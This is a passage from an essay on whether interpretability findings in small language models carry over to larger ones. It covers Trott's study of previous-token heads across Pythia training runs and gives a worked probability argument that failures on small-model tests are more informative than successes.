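Even with better test models, researchers still need a way to tell which findings should carry over to other models. Trott treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study a few models, each with its own design, starting weights and training data, and want to draw conclusions about many others. They first have to say in what respect a mechanism in one model is the same as a mechanism in another.

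Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They may do the same job (function), occupy the same layer or relative depth (position), appear at the same point in training (development), connect to other components in the same way (relation), or occupy matching regions of the space of weights or activations (configuration). A finding can carry over in some respects but not others. To control a new model, researchers can use a match in function to decide what to look for, but only a match in position would let them intervene without searching again.

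Trott studied previous-token heads in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia. Trott ran each model on the same stories at 16 points in training and measured how strongly each head attended to the preceding token. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention across all sizes and runs. The larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and the heads eventually became more selective.

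The heads' positions varied even among models of the same size. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. An intervention on a particular head could therefore miss its target if the same model were retrained.

The average correlation between two models' attention curves was 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use them for the same purpose. The models shared a design and training data, and Trott deliberately chose a simple mechanism, reasoning that if findings generalize at all, they should generalize here. The success makes it reasonable to look for similar patterns in harder cases, but it doesn't show that refusal or honesty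 will work the same way in a frontier model.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest that an explanation may hold at the level of the algorithm even when the individual components change. That fits the results from the larger Pythia models, where the indirect-object algorithm was more stable than the heads that carried it out. If automated tools could quickly find the components in each new model, their positions would matter less, and the search method would have to carry over instead. Trott acknowledges this possibility but argues that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found.

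### Why a small-model failure says more than a success

Small models allow experiments that would be too expensive at 70 billion parameters. Szablewski and colleagues trained more than 150 models to compare training methods. Trott could analyse nine runs of every size on a laptop. Krishnan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how often each person appeared in the training data. Much of the evidence that test cases inflate expectations also comes from small models.

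Small models also make it easier to check research methods. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay defending toy models in neuroscience, describes a network with a single hidden neuron in which researchers could work out exactly what each part did. Silencing one part at a time led to wrong conclusions about how the network worked, so they developed a method that silences combinations of parts, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. The essay argues that if a method fails in a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would disappear at scale.

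A success is weaker evidence than a failure, because a method can pass an easy test for reasons that won't apply elsewhere. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new methods would work in large models, and that on an easy small-model test, 95% of those 300 succeed, but so do 60% of the other 700. Then only 285 of the 705 successes come from methods that would work in large models. A success raises the chance that a method would work in a large model from 30% to only about 40%, while a failure lowers it to about 5%.

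Success on a harder test is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the methods that would work in large models pass the test, and only 15% of the others do. A success then raises the chance that a method would work in large models to 70%, while a failure still lowers it to 9%. Researchers can therefore learn more without using a larger model by including test models that are hard to read, such as Szablewski and colleagues' students.

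Failure in a small model isn't conclusive, however. The model may lack the ability being studied, as the smaller Chinchilla models did with multiple-choice letters. The method may also work better in larger models, as selective gradient masking did in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that their models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviours, such as deception. An activation oracle that fails to detect a fondness for submarines in a 1-billion-parameter model may also fail to detect deception in a larger one, but researchers would have to test that directly.
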